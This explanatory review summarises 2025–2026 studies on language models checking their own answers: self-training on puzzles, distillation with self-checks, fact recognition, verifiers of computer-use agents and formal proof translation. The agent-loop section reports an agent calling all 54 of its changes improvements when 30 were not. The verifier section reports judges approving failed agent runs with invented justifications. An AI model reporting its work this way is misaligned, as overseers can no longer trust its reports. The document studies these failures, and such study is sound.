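Closed-loop training would be most valuable if practice on problems that a model can check also helped it with harder ones. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* with knights-and-knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. For example, Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Anna and I are both knights". If Anna were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then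 his statement would be true and Anna would be a knight, a contradiction. So Anna is a knight and Ben is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations, from four with two people to 256 with eight.

The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as wrong if at least 60% were unfavourable. Qi and colleagues discarded the rest and paired accepted solutions with rejected ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

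−log σ(β × (gain of the accepted solution − gain of the rejected one)).

The gain is the change in a solution's log-probability since training began, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the accepted solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

In one variant, the model also explained what was wrong with a solution and revised it, for up to four rounds. Each pair then consisted of a rejected solution and the accepted revision that followed it. The table shows the results for two Gemma 3 models, where "own" means training on the model's own verdicts and "correct" means training on correct labels.

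| Model and training | Puzzles in training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | – | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| 4B, own | 2–3 people | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| 4B, own with revision | 2–3 people | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| 4B, own, three rounds | 2–3 people | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| 4B, correct | 2–3 people | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
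| 4B, own then correct | 2–3 people | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| 4B, own, two stages | 2–3, then 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| 4B, correct, two stages | 2–3, then 4–5 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |
| 12B, before training | – | 77.7% | 51.9% | 24.4% | 47.5% |
| 12B, own | 2–3 people | 84.8% | 55.0% | 26.2% | 51.1% |
| 12B, own with revision | 2–3 people | 84.8% | 58.7% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
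| 12B, correct | 2–3 people | 86.8% | 60.3% | 27.0% | 53.6% |

Training the 4B model on its own verdicts on small puzzles also improved its accuracy on larger ones. On puzzles with six to eight people, one round of training raised accuracy from 10.3% to 17.5%. Training on correct labels raised it to 21.4%, so the model's own verdicts produced about two thirds as much improvement.

The gap in results between training on the model's own verdicts and training on correct labels grew with more training. After a first round on its own verdicts, the 4B model reached 43.3% overall with a second round on its own verdicts and 53.2% with a second round on correct labels. On the largest puzzles, it reached 20.3% and 30.2% respectively. A third round on its own verdicts added less than one percentage point overall.

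Qi and colleagues estimate the usual gap between the two kinds of label at 8 to 13 points. That range compares every method with the best result for correct labels, about 53%, which took two rounds of training. After one round, the gap was 5.9 points.

Training on larger puzzles did not help much without correct labels. A model trained with correct labels on puzzles with two or three people scored 46.6%. After further training on puzzles with four or five people, it scored 53.3% with correct labels and between 45.4% and 48.0% with its own verdicts, depending on the threshold for accepting a solution. The model's verdicts on the larger puzzles apparently added little to what it had already learned.

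When trained on its own verdicts, the 12B model scored within a point of its result with correct labels, which is inside the margin of error. But the comparison favours the model's own verdicts, because only they were combined with up to four rounds of revision. Qi and colleagues also trained the 12B model for only one round with correct labels, and the 4B model's largest improvement on hard puzzles came in the second round. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 12B model gained only about three points with either kind of label.

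### When poor verdicts are good enough

The 4B model improved even though it was a poor judge. Qi and colleagues tested it on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions to the training puzzles, and it accepted 52% of the correct ones and 42% of the wrong ones.

A simple calculation shows why this can be enough. Only pairs with one correct and one wrong solution teach the model anything about correctness. If these two rates, a and b, are the same for every puzzle, the ratio of pairs in the right order to pairs in the wrong order is

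a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)).

For the 4B model this ratio is 1.5, so 60% of the mixed pairs favour the correct solution, and training can average out some of the errors. For Gemma 3 1B, which accepted 16 of the 50 correct solutions and 15 of the wrong ones, the ratio is only 1.1. Training on its own verdicts changed that model's overall accuracy from 7.8% to between 5.6% and 8.4%, depending on the threshold, while training on correct labels raised it to 12.5%.

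After one round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 of 50 correct solutions and 9 of 50 wrong ones, an odds ratio of 7.4. The second round brought only a small gain, although better verdicts should have made it much more effective.

One possible reason is that the model had less left to sharpen. Qi and colleagues found that the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts hardly changed over three rounds, going from 78.0% to 78.8%, while the accuracy of a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. The model produced correct solutions more often, but mostly to puzzles it could already solve with enough attempts. Qi and colleagues don't report the same measure for training with correct labels, so that training may also have worked mainly by sharpening.

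The results for Gemma 3 4B may not be typical. On the same puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 17.3% to 19.4%, with or without revision, whereas training on correct labels raised it to 30.6%. The threshold also matters. Gemma 3 12B scored 51.1% with a threshold of 60% but 47.5% with one of 80%, which is no better than before training. The best threshold is hard to find without a test set that has correct answers.

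### Other reasoning tasks

Qi and colleagues repeated the basic method with about 20,000 training pairs from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. The table shows accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and on the logic puzzles, before and after training. TabMWP contains word problems based on tables.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hardest MATH problems | TabMWP | Knights and knaves |
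|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.2% → 89.0% | 75.8% → 77.4% | 53.7% → 55.1% | 84.5% → 87.4% | 31.0% → 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2% → 90.6% | 73.5% → 76.0% | 49.7% → 51.5% | 91.9% → 92.3% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

No gain exceeded three points. Doubling the number of pairs to 40,000 brought little further improvement for Gemma 3 4B, and its scores on TabMWP and the logic puzzles fell slightly. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's verdicts are less reliable on open-ended problems, where a flawed argument can look plausible. They could not test this against correct labels, because many of the problems have no answer that a program can check.

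Another possible reason is that sharpening, which mainly makes solutions the model can already produce more frequent, has less room to raise accuracy on MATH-500 than on the logic puzzles. Before training, Gemma 3 4B's pass@32 was only 18 points above its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 47 points on the logic puzzles.

### Stricter checks in Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, obtained larger gains with much stricter checking. They worked with Qwen3 models that had already trained as reasoning models, and used about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions from OpenThoughts without the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, and every solution had to pass three checks by the same model:

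- *Cycle consistency*: the model sees only the solution, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question.
- *Factual errors*: it looks for false statements, miscalculations and faulty logic.
- *Correctness*: it works out its own solution and accepts the candidate only if that is complete and correct.

Lee and Liang ran each check five times and rejected the solution if any verdict was unfavourable. They kept the first accepted solution to each question and trained the model to imitate it. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on single attempts. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

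| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 39.3% | 50.8% | 8.5% | 45.1% | 37.5% |
| After training on unchecked solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% | 56.1% | 9.7% | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| After training on accepted solutions | 69.3% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 41.9% |

The average gain was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The paper's summary gives 16.7 points for mathematics, which is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks. In the same three subjects, Qwen3-8B gained 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0 points, and Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1.

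Training on unchecked solutions is the most useful control because it separates the effect of the checks from the effect of further training. In mathematics and science, training on unchecked solutions produced part of the gain. In programming, it made the model worse, so the improvement there depended on the checks.

The headline setting was also unusually successful. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations, with one, four or eight solutions per question and one, three or five repeats of each check. Averaged over all nine, the gain with checking was 3.9 points in mathematics, compared with 2.4 for unchecked solutions, and 3.6 points in science, compared with 3.3. In programming, the average was a gain of 2.3 points with checking and a loss of 1.6 without it, and all nine settings had a better average than unchecked solutions. The benefit of checking is therefore clear for programming, plausible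 for mathematics and doubtful for science.

Much of the headline result in mathematics comes from AIME 2026, where the best setting scored 69.3% and the other eight scored between 60.3% and 64.0%. Ten percentage points on this test correspond to three problems. Lee and Liang averaged ten attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but not the luck of a single training run.

With eight solutions and five repeats, simply asking the model whether the answer was correct produced an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the three checks. However, the three checks used four times as many model calls, because cycle consistency takes two, so the comparison does not show that they work better for the same amount of computation. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question also produced a gain of 4.9 points, perhaps because it gave too much weight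 to questions with many accepted solutions.

Another control used the same checks only at test time. The untrained model wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem and returned one that passed. This takes up to 168 model calls per problem, while the trained model answers in one. The trained models still did better in five of six comparisons on AIME and HMMT, although most of the differences were small. Qwen3-4B scored 69.3% on AIME and 46.0% on HMMT with training, compared with 68.0% and 45.3% with test-time checks. Lee and Liang did not test a majority vote over eight solutions, which would have needed far fewer model calls than the checks.

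Some of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B scored 16.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its outputs probably had no readable answer. Training raised the score to 26.4%, which is about the level of guessing. Lee and Liang had removed incomplete solutions from the training data, so even unchecked solutions could teach a model to finish.

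Lee and Liang's results are closer to those of Qi and colleagues than they appear from the headline numbers. On MATH-500, which both used, Qwen3-4B gained 2.2 points, compared with 1.6 for Gemma 3 4B and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and Liang found their largest gains on harder contests, where the model had more room to improve. They did not run a version that used the correct answers to select solutions, so the gap between using the model's own verdicts and using correct labels is unknown for their method.

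Lee and Liang also relied on correct answers outside the training data, using benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to test. This can hide a decline late in training. They trained each model on a single batch of its own solutions, whereas the models that collapsed in He and colleagues' experiments kept generating new labels as they changed. A developer repeating the process over several rounds would need at least a small set of problems with known answers to notice when accuracy falls, because the model's own reward can keep rising even then.

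## From maths to facts, software agents and formal proofs

Most of the results so far come from problems with a short answer that a program can grade. Outside mathematics, a model may have to recall a fact, judge whether an agent has finished a job, or decide whether a formal statement means the same as the original. Checking helps with these tasks mainly when it gives the model evidence it lacked when it answered.

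### Evidence that solving did not provide

Suppose a model gives x = 3 as a solution to x³ + 2x = 33. Substituting 3 gives 27 + 6 = 33, which is a different calculation from the one that produced the answer. A mistake in the solution will almost certainly show up, because a wrong value will not satisfy the equation. Now suppose the model gives the year in which two countries signed a treaty. When asked whether the year is right, it relies on the same memory that produced the answer, which fits the tiny gains that Song and colleagues found on factual questions.

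An easy check is useful only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that small models failed to check Sudoku grids because their training text contained many examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. The differences between tasks that Lu and colleagues found across 37 models broadly fit this explanation.

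### Recognising a fact before recalling it

People often recognise a name they could not recall, and language models can do something similar. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this difference between recognition and recall arises by teaching models 150 invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 series, on ten differently worded sentences per fact, none of which were questions. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one.

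Every model learned to recognise the facts before it could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up, but it never did for the smallest Phi-4 model. One likely reason is that recognition requires choosing between two words, while recall requires producing the whole name. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed but recognition declined more slowly.

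The same pattern appeared in commercial models tested on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Given a correct and an altered score for the same game, it would therefore accept only the correct one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the altered one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12).

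This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found almost no gain from checking facts. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models could already recall the answers to Song and colleagues' questions as well as they could recognise them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, since the largest model answered only 41% of those questions correctly.

A better explanation is where the wrong answers came from. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues created wrong answers by altering the correct score by up to ten points. A model has no particular reason to believe a randomly altered score, but it found its own wrong answer plausible. With the rates above, 87% of accepted answers would be correct. If the model accepted 60% of its own wrong scores instead of 12%, that share would fall to 57%. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection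 among a model's own answers, so their results are better evidence that models can settle other people's factual disputes than that models can correct themselves.

Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, but this did not help much either. The table shows averages over the three kinds of fact.

| Model | Facts recalled | Correct statements accepted | Altered statements accepted |
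|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% → 45% | 82% → 90% | 36% → 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% → 31% | 71% → 91% | 46% → 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% → 64% | 82% → 86% | 17% → 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 89% → 90% | 25% → 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35% → 35% | 78% → 63% | 44% → 37% |

Recall stayed the same, as one would expect if reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. The GPT models mostly became more willing to accept any statement.

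A second model is only a partial safeguard. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered basketball score 17.2% of the time, more than twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

### Accepting an old answer and a new one

Davidson and colleagues also tested what happens when facts change. They replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. When asked for the fact, the models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to check a statement, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state. It arises because the new sentences include the new answer but no statement that the old one is wrong.

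News and reference texts usually work the same way, so a model that learns who holds an office now may never be trained on a statement that the predecessor has left. A majority vote would handle such a case better than a verifier, because most samples would give the current office-holder, while the verifier would accept either name.

Davidson and colleagues looked for this effect in commercial models with the weekly Billboard song chart. They asked whether a song had held a certain position in a given week, and sometimes chose a song that had held that position in a nearby week. Using such a song instead of a random one from the top ten reduced the odds that the model would reject the claim by about 40%, both for GPT-5.4 and for Gemini 3 Flash. But a song that was third last week is probably close to third this week, so the claim is also closer to the truth, which makes the invented facts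 cleaner evidence.

### Judging whether an agent has finished

An agent that operates a computer leaves a record of screenshots and actions. There is no simple test for what the user wanted or whether the agent achieved it, and judging the record requires deciding both. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a dozen models as judges of about 1,300 such records. The tasks came from VisualWebArena, which imitates shopping and discussion websites, and OSWorld, which uses ordinary desktop programs. Scripts with access to the state of the website or computer determined whether the agent had really succeeded.

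The verifiers accepted most successful runs, but also many failed ones. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain type might search for it and buy the first result. A verifier would often approve this and write a justification, although the agent had never compared prices. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency *agreement bias* and propose a two-step remedy. The table shows the bias in six of the models and the effect of the remedy.

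| Verifier | Successful runs accepted: usual check → two steps | Failed runs accepted: usual check → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% → 89% | 56% → 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% → 89% | 49% → 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% |

The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash in VisualWebArena and on UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating computers, in OSWorld. The GPT and Llama verifiers came from other families and still accepted many failures, so a shared origin cannot be the only cause. Familiar prose is an unlikely cause because the verifiers saw screenshots and actions rather than text written by the agent. Using the same model as agent and verifier could still lead to more failures being accepted, but Andrade and colleagues did not compare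 related and unrelated verifiers of equal strength.

Stronger verifiers accepted fewer failures, and GPT-5 did best. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of late 2026 may accept fewer. However, Andrade and colleagues also found more false acceptances when the agent was stronger, so the rate may not fall much if agents and verifiers both improve.

Repeating the check did not help on VisualWebArena, where Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 53% of failed runs with a single check and 52% with a majority vote over several. The choice of labels mattered more. The verifier could normally answer "success", "partial success" or "failure", and Andrade and colleagues counted a partial success as a failure. When they removed the "partial success" option, the verifier accepted 64% of failed runs.

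### Stating the goal before seeing the result

The remedy is called *self-grounded verification*. The model first sees the task and the opening screenshot, but not what the agent did, and describes what a successful run should look like. It then receives the full record and judges it against that description. For the shopping task, the description might say that the agent should sort the products by price, which makes it easy to notice when the record has no such step. MirageCheck, which Jin and colleagues developed for medical images, similarly hides the answer while the model makes its observation.

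This suggests that the verifiers often had the knowledge of what to look for but did not use it when given a plausible record. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates imply that the share of accepted runs that had actually succeeded rose from 60% to 72% on VisualWebArena and from 43% to 58% on OSWorld.

The verifiers also rejected a few more of the successful runs. Some of these rejections are defensible, because the scripts count a purchase as successful if the agent buys the first search result without comparing prices and it happens to be the cheapest.

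The two-step verifier's better verdicts also helped when it supervised agents as they worked. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with the usual verifier and 54% with the two-step one. On OSWorld, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. On VisualWebArena, the agent used 1.5 times as many tokens with the usual verifier as it did alone, and 2.2 times as many with the two-step one. Some of the two-step verifier's advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens, although the usual verifier's extra tokens raised the completion rate by only one percentage point.

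### Agent loops without outside evidence

Some agents work in a loop, changing a product and deciding whether each change improved it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent a website and asked it to increase the number of sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated sign-ups from the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear button to click. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six changes each.

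| Who decides | Useful changes kept | Other changes kept | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its changes to the website as improvements, but 30 of them did not increase sign-ups. In one run that relied on the agent's reports, three changes raised sign-ups from a starting level of about 33 to 104. Three more, including a customer quotation and an extra form field, then lowered them to 91.

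The agent's report is a weaker test than self-verification, because nobody asked the model to examine the change in a fresh prompt. The stronger model is a more informative comparison. It saw the website's full text and every change, but nothing that showed how users would respond. Although its prompt warned against decorative additions, it kept four harmful changes and rejected three useful ones.

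In a second task, the website had to meet five written requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same judge made no mistakes on this task. Park and Choi conclude that the judge's access to evidence mattered more than its ability.

The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model, and Park and Choi wrote the simulator's rules themselves. The simulator also counted only sign-ups, so it rewarded the agent for removing the step that confirms a user's email address. The judge objected that this would bring in unverified accounts, which is a reasonable concern. An outside measure can therefore mislead if it leaves out something that matters.

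### Checks that a program runs

A model can also write a test and let a computer run it. In the AIME problem with the answer 601, a short program can try all 45,451 triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and count those that satisfy the second equation. The result doesn't depend on whether the model finds an argument convincing, but the program has to be right. If it starts each number at 1 instead of 0, it misses the six arrangements of (0, 100, 200), returns 595 and rejects the correct answer.

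In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) measured how good such tests are. A model writes several small sets of Python functions, each of which checks one property of an answer. Over 20 rounds, the system runs the functions on answers labelled correct or wrong, and the model revises the functions using examples they misjudged. The final sets each contain one to six functions.

The table shows how well the functions GPT-5.4 wrote predicted whether an answer was correct. It uses F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a check misses cases or raises false alarms. ComplexFuncBench tests whether a model calls software functions properly, and IFBench tests whether it follows detailed instructions.

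| Benchmark | First draft | After revision | After revision, on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2025 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| IFBench | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

The first drafts of the checking functions were often useless. GPT-4.1, which wrote the answers, got 36.7% of the AIME problems right, so a function that rejected every answer would have an F1 score of 38.8, averaged over the correct and wrong classes. The first drafts from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored exactly 38.8, so they probably rejected every answer.

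The improvement came from labelled examples, which self-verification is supposed to make unnecessary. The final scores are also biased upward, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same answers that guided the revision. The last column shows that some checks work on another model's answers, but those new answers, by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are to the same problems, so the checks remain untested on new ones.

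A language model also remains part of the check. Before the functions run, it extracts the values they need, such as the final answer or the equations in a solution. If the model copies a value wrongly, the program will test the wrong value.

Even so, the checks helped the generator. When GPT-4.1 could call the best set of checks for each benchmark before finishing its answer, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where many instructions concern things a program can count or match. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on AIME (four of the 60 problems), 3.9 on LiveCodeBench and 1.6 on ComplexFuncBench.

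### Proving the wrong theorem

Formal proofs provide the strictest check. Lean and Isabelle are *proof assistants*, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from its assumptions. But someone must first translate the problem from ordinary language, and the proof assistant cannot check whether the translation is faithful. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids translation by using a model to judge proofs in ordinary language, but its judgements lack the guarantee that a proof assistant gives.

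Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Gold Standards*, give examples of faulty translations that people wrote for widely used benchmarks. One problem asks for the minimum of

(9x² sin² x + 4) / (x sin x) for 0 < x < π,

which is 12. The formal version states only that the expression is always at least 12. It leaves out that the expression ever equals 12. If a model wrongly answered 11, the same kind of translation would give a true theorem, "always at least 11", and the proof assistant would accept a correct proof of it. In another example, the translator left out a minus sign and produced a false theorem, so no correct solution could pass.

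To study such faults, Zhang and colleagues selected benchmark problems whose official translations GPT-4.1 had marked as possibly wrong. Lean accepted all 25 translations selected from miniF2F, a set of contest problems, as valid formal statements, but a human expert judged that only 40% preserved the logic of the original problems. The rate for the whole benchmark would be much higher, because this sample was chosen for likely errors.

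A proof assistant therefore narrows the verifier's task. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) explains that Lean settles the formal part exactly and judges are needed only for the meaning. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a judge for the meaning that copies out each condition and conclusion of the original problem, then compares them one by one with the formal version. A single serious mismatch, such as an added condition or a weaker conclusion, makes the translation unfaithful, so this rule would catch the missing minimum.

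Zhang and colleagues also found that judges do better when they answer separate questions. They compared judges' rankings of three translations of the same problem with those of two human experts. On miniF2F, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the experts on about 59% of pairs when it gave one overall score. When it judged properties such as quantities, relations and operators separately, it agreed with one expert on 73% of pairs and with the other on 64%. The experts agreed with each other on only 70% of pairs, so their rankings are an uncertain standard.

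### Do judges favour their own translations?

Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of whether judges prefer translations by models from their own series. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored GPT-4.1's and Qwen2.5-7B's translations of miniF2F problems. The scores range from 0 to 1 and include the proof assistant's verdict on whether the statement is valid.

| Formal language and judge | GPT-4.1's translations | Qwen2.5-7B's translations | Difference |
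|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.891 | 0.703 | 0.188 |
| Lean, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.621 | 0.461 | 0.160 |
| Isabelle, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| Isabelle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.773 | 0.623 | 0.150 |

Both judges preferred GPT-4.1's translations, and Zhang and colleagues report no evidence that judges favour their own series. The gap was smaller in the Qwen judge's scores than in the GPT judge's, as it would be if each slightly favoured its own series, but the Qwen judge also used the scale differently and gave every model lower scores. In relative terms, its preference for GPT-4.1 in Lean was larger, at 35% compared with the GPT judge's 27%. With two judges and no human scores for these translations, the test can rule out a preference strong enough to reverse the ranking, but not a modest one. Neither judge scored its own translations, so the test did not measure self-preference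 in the strict sense.
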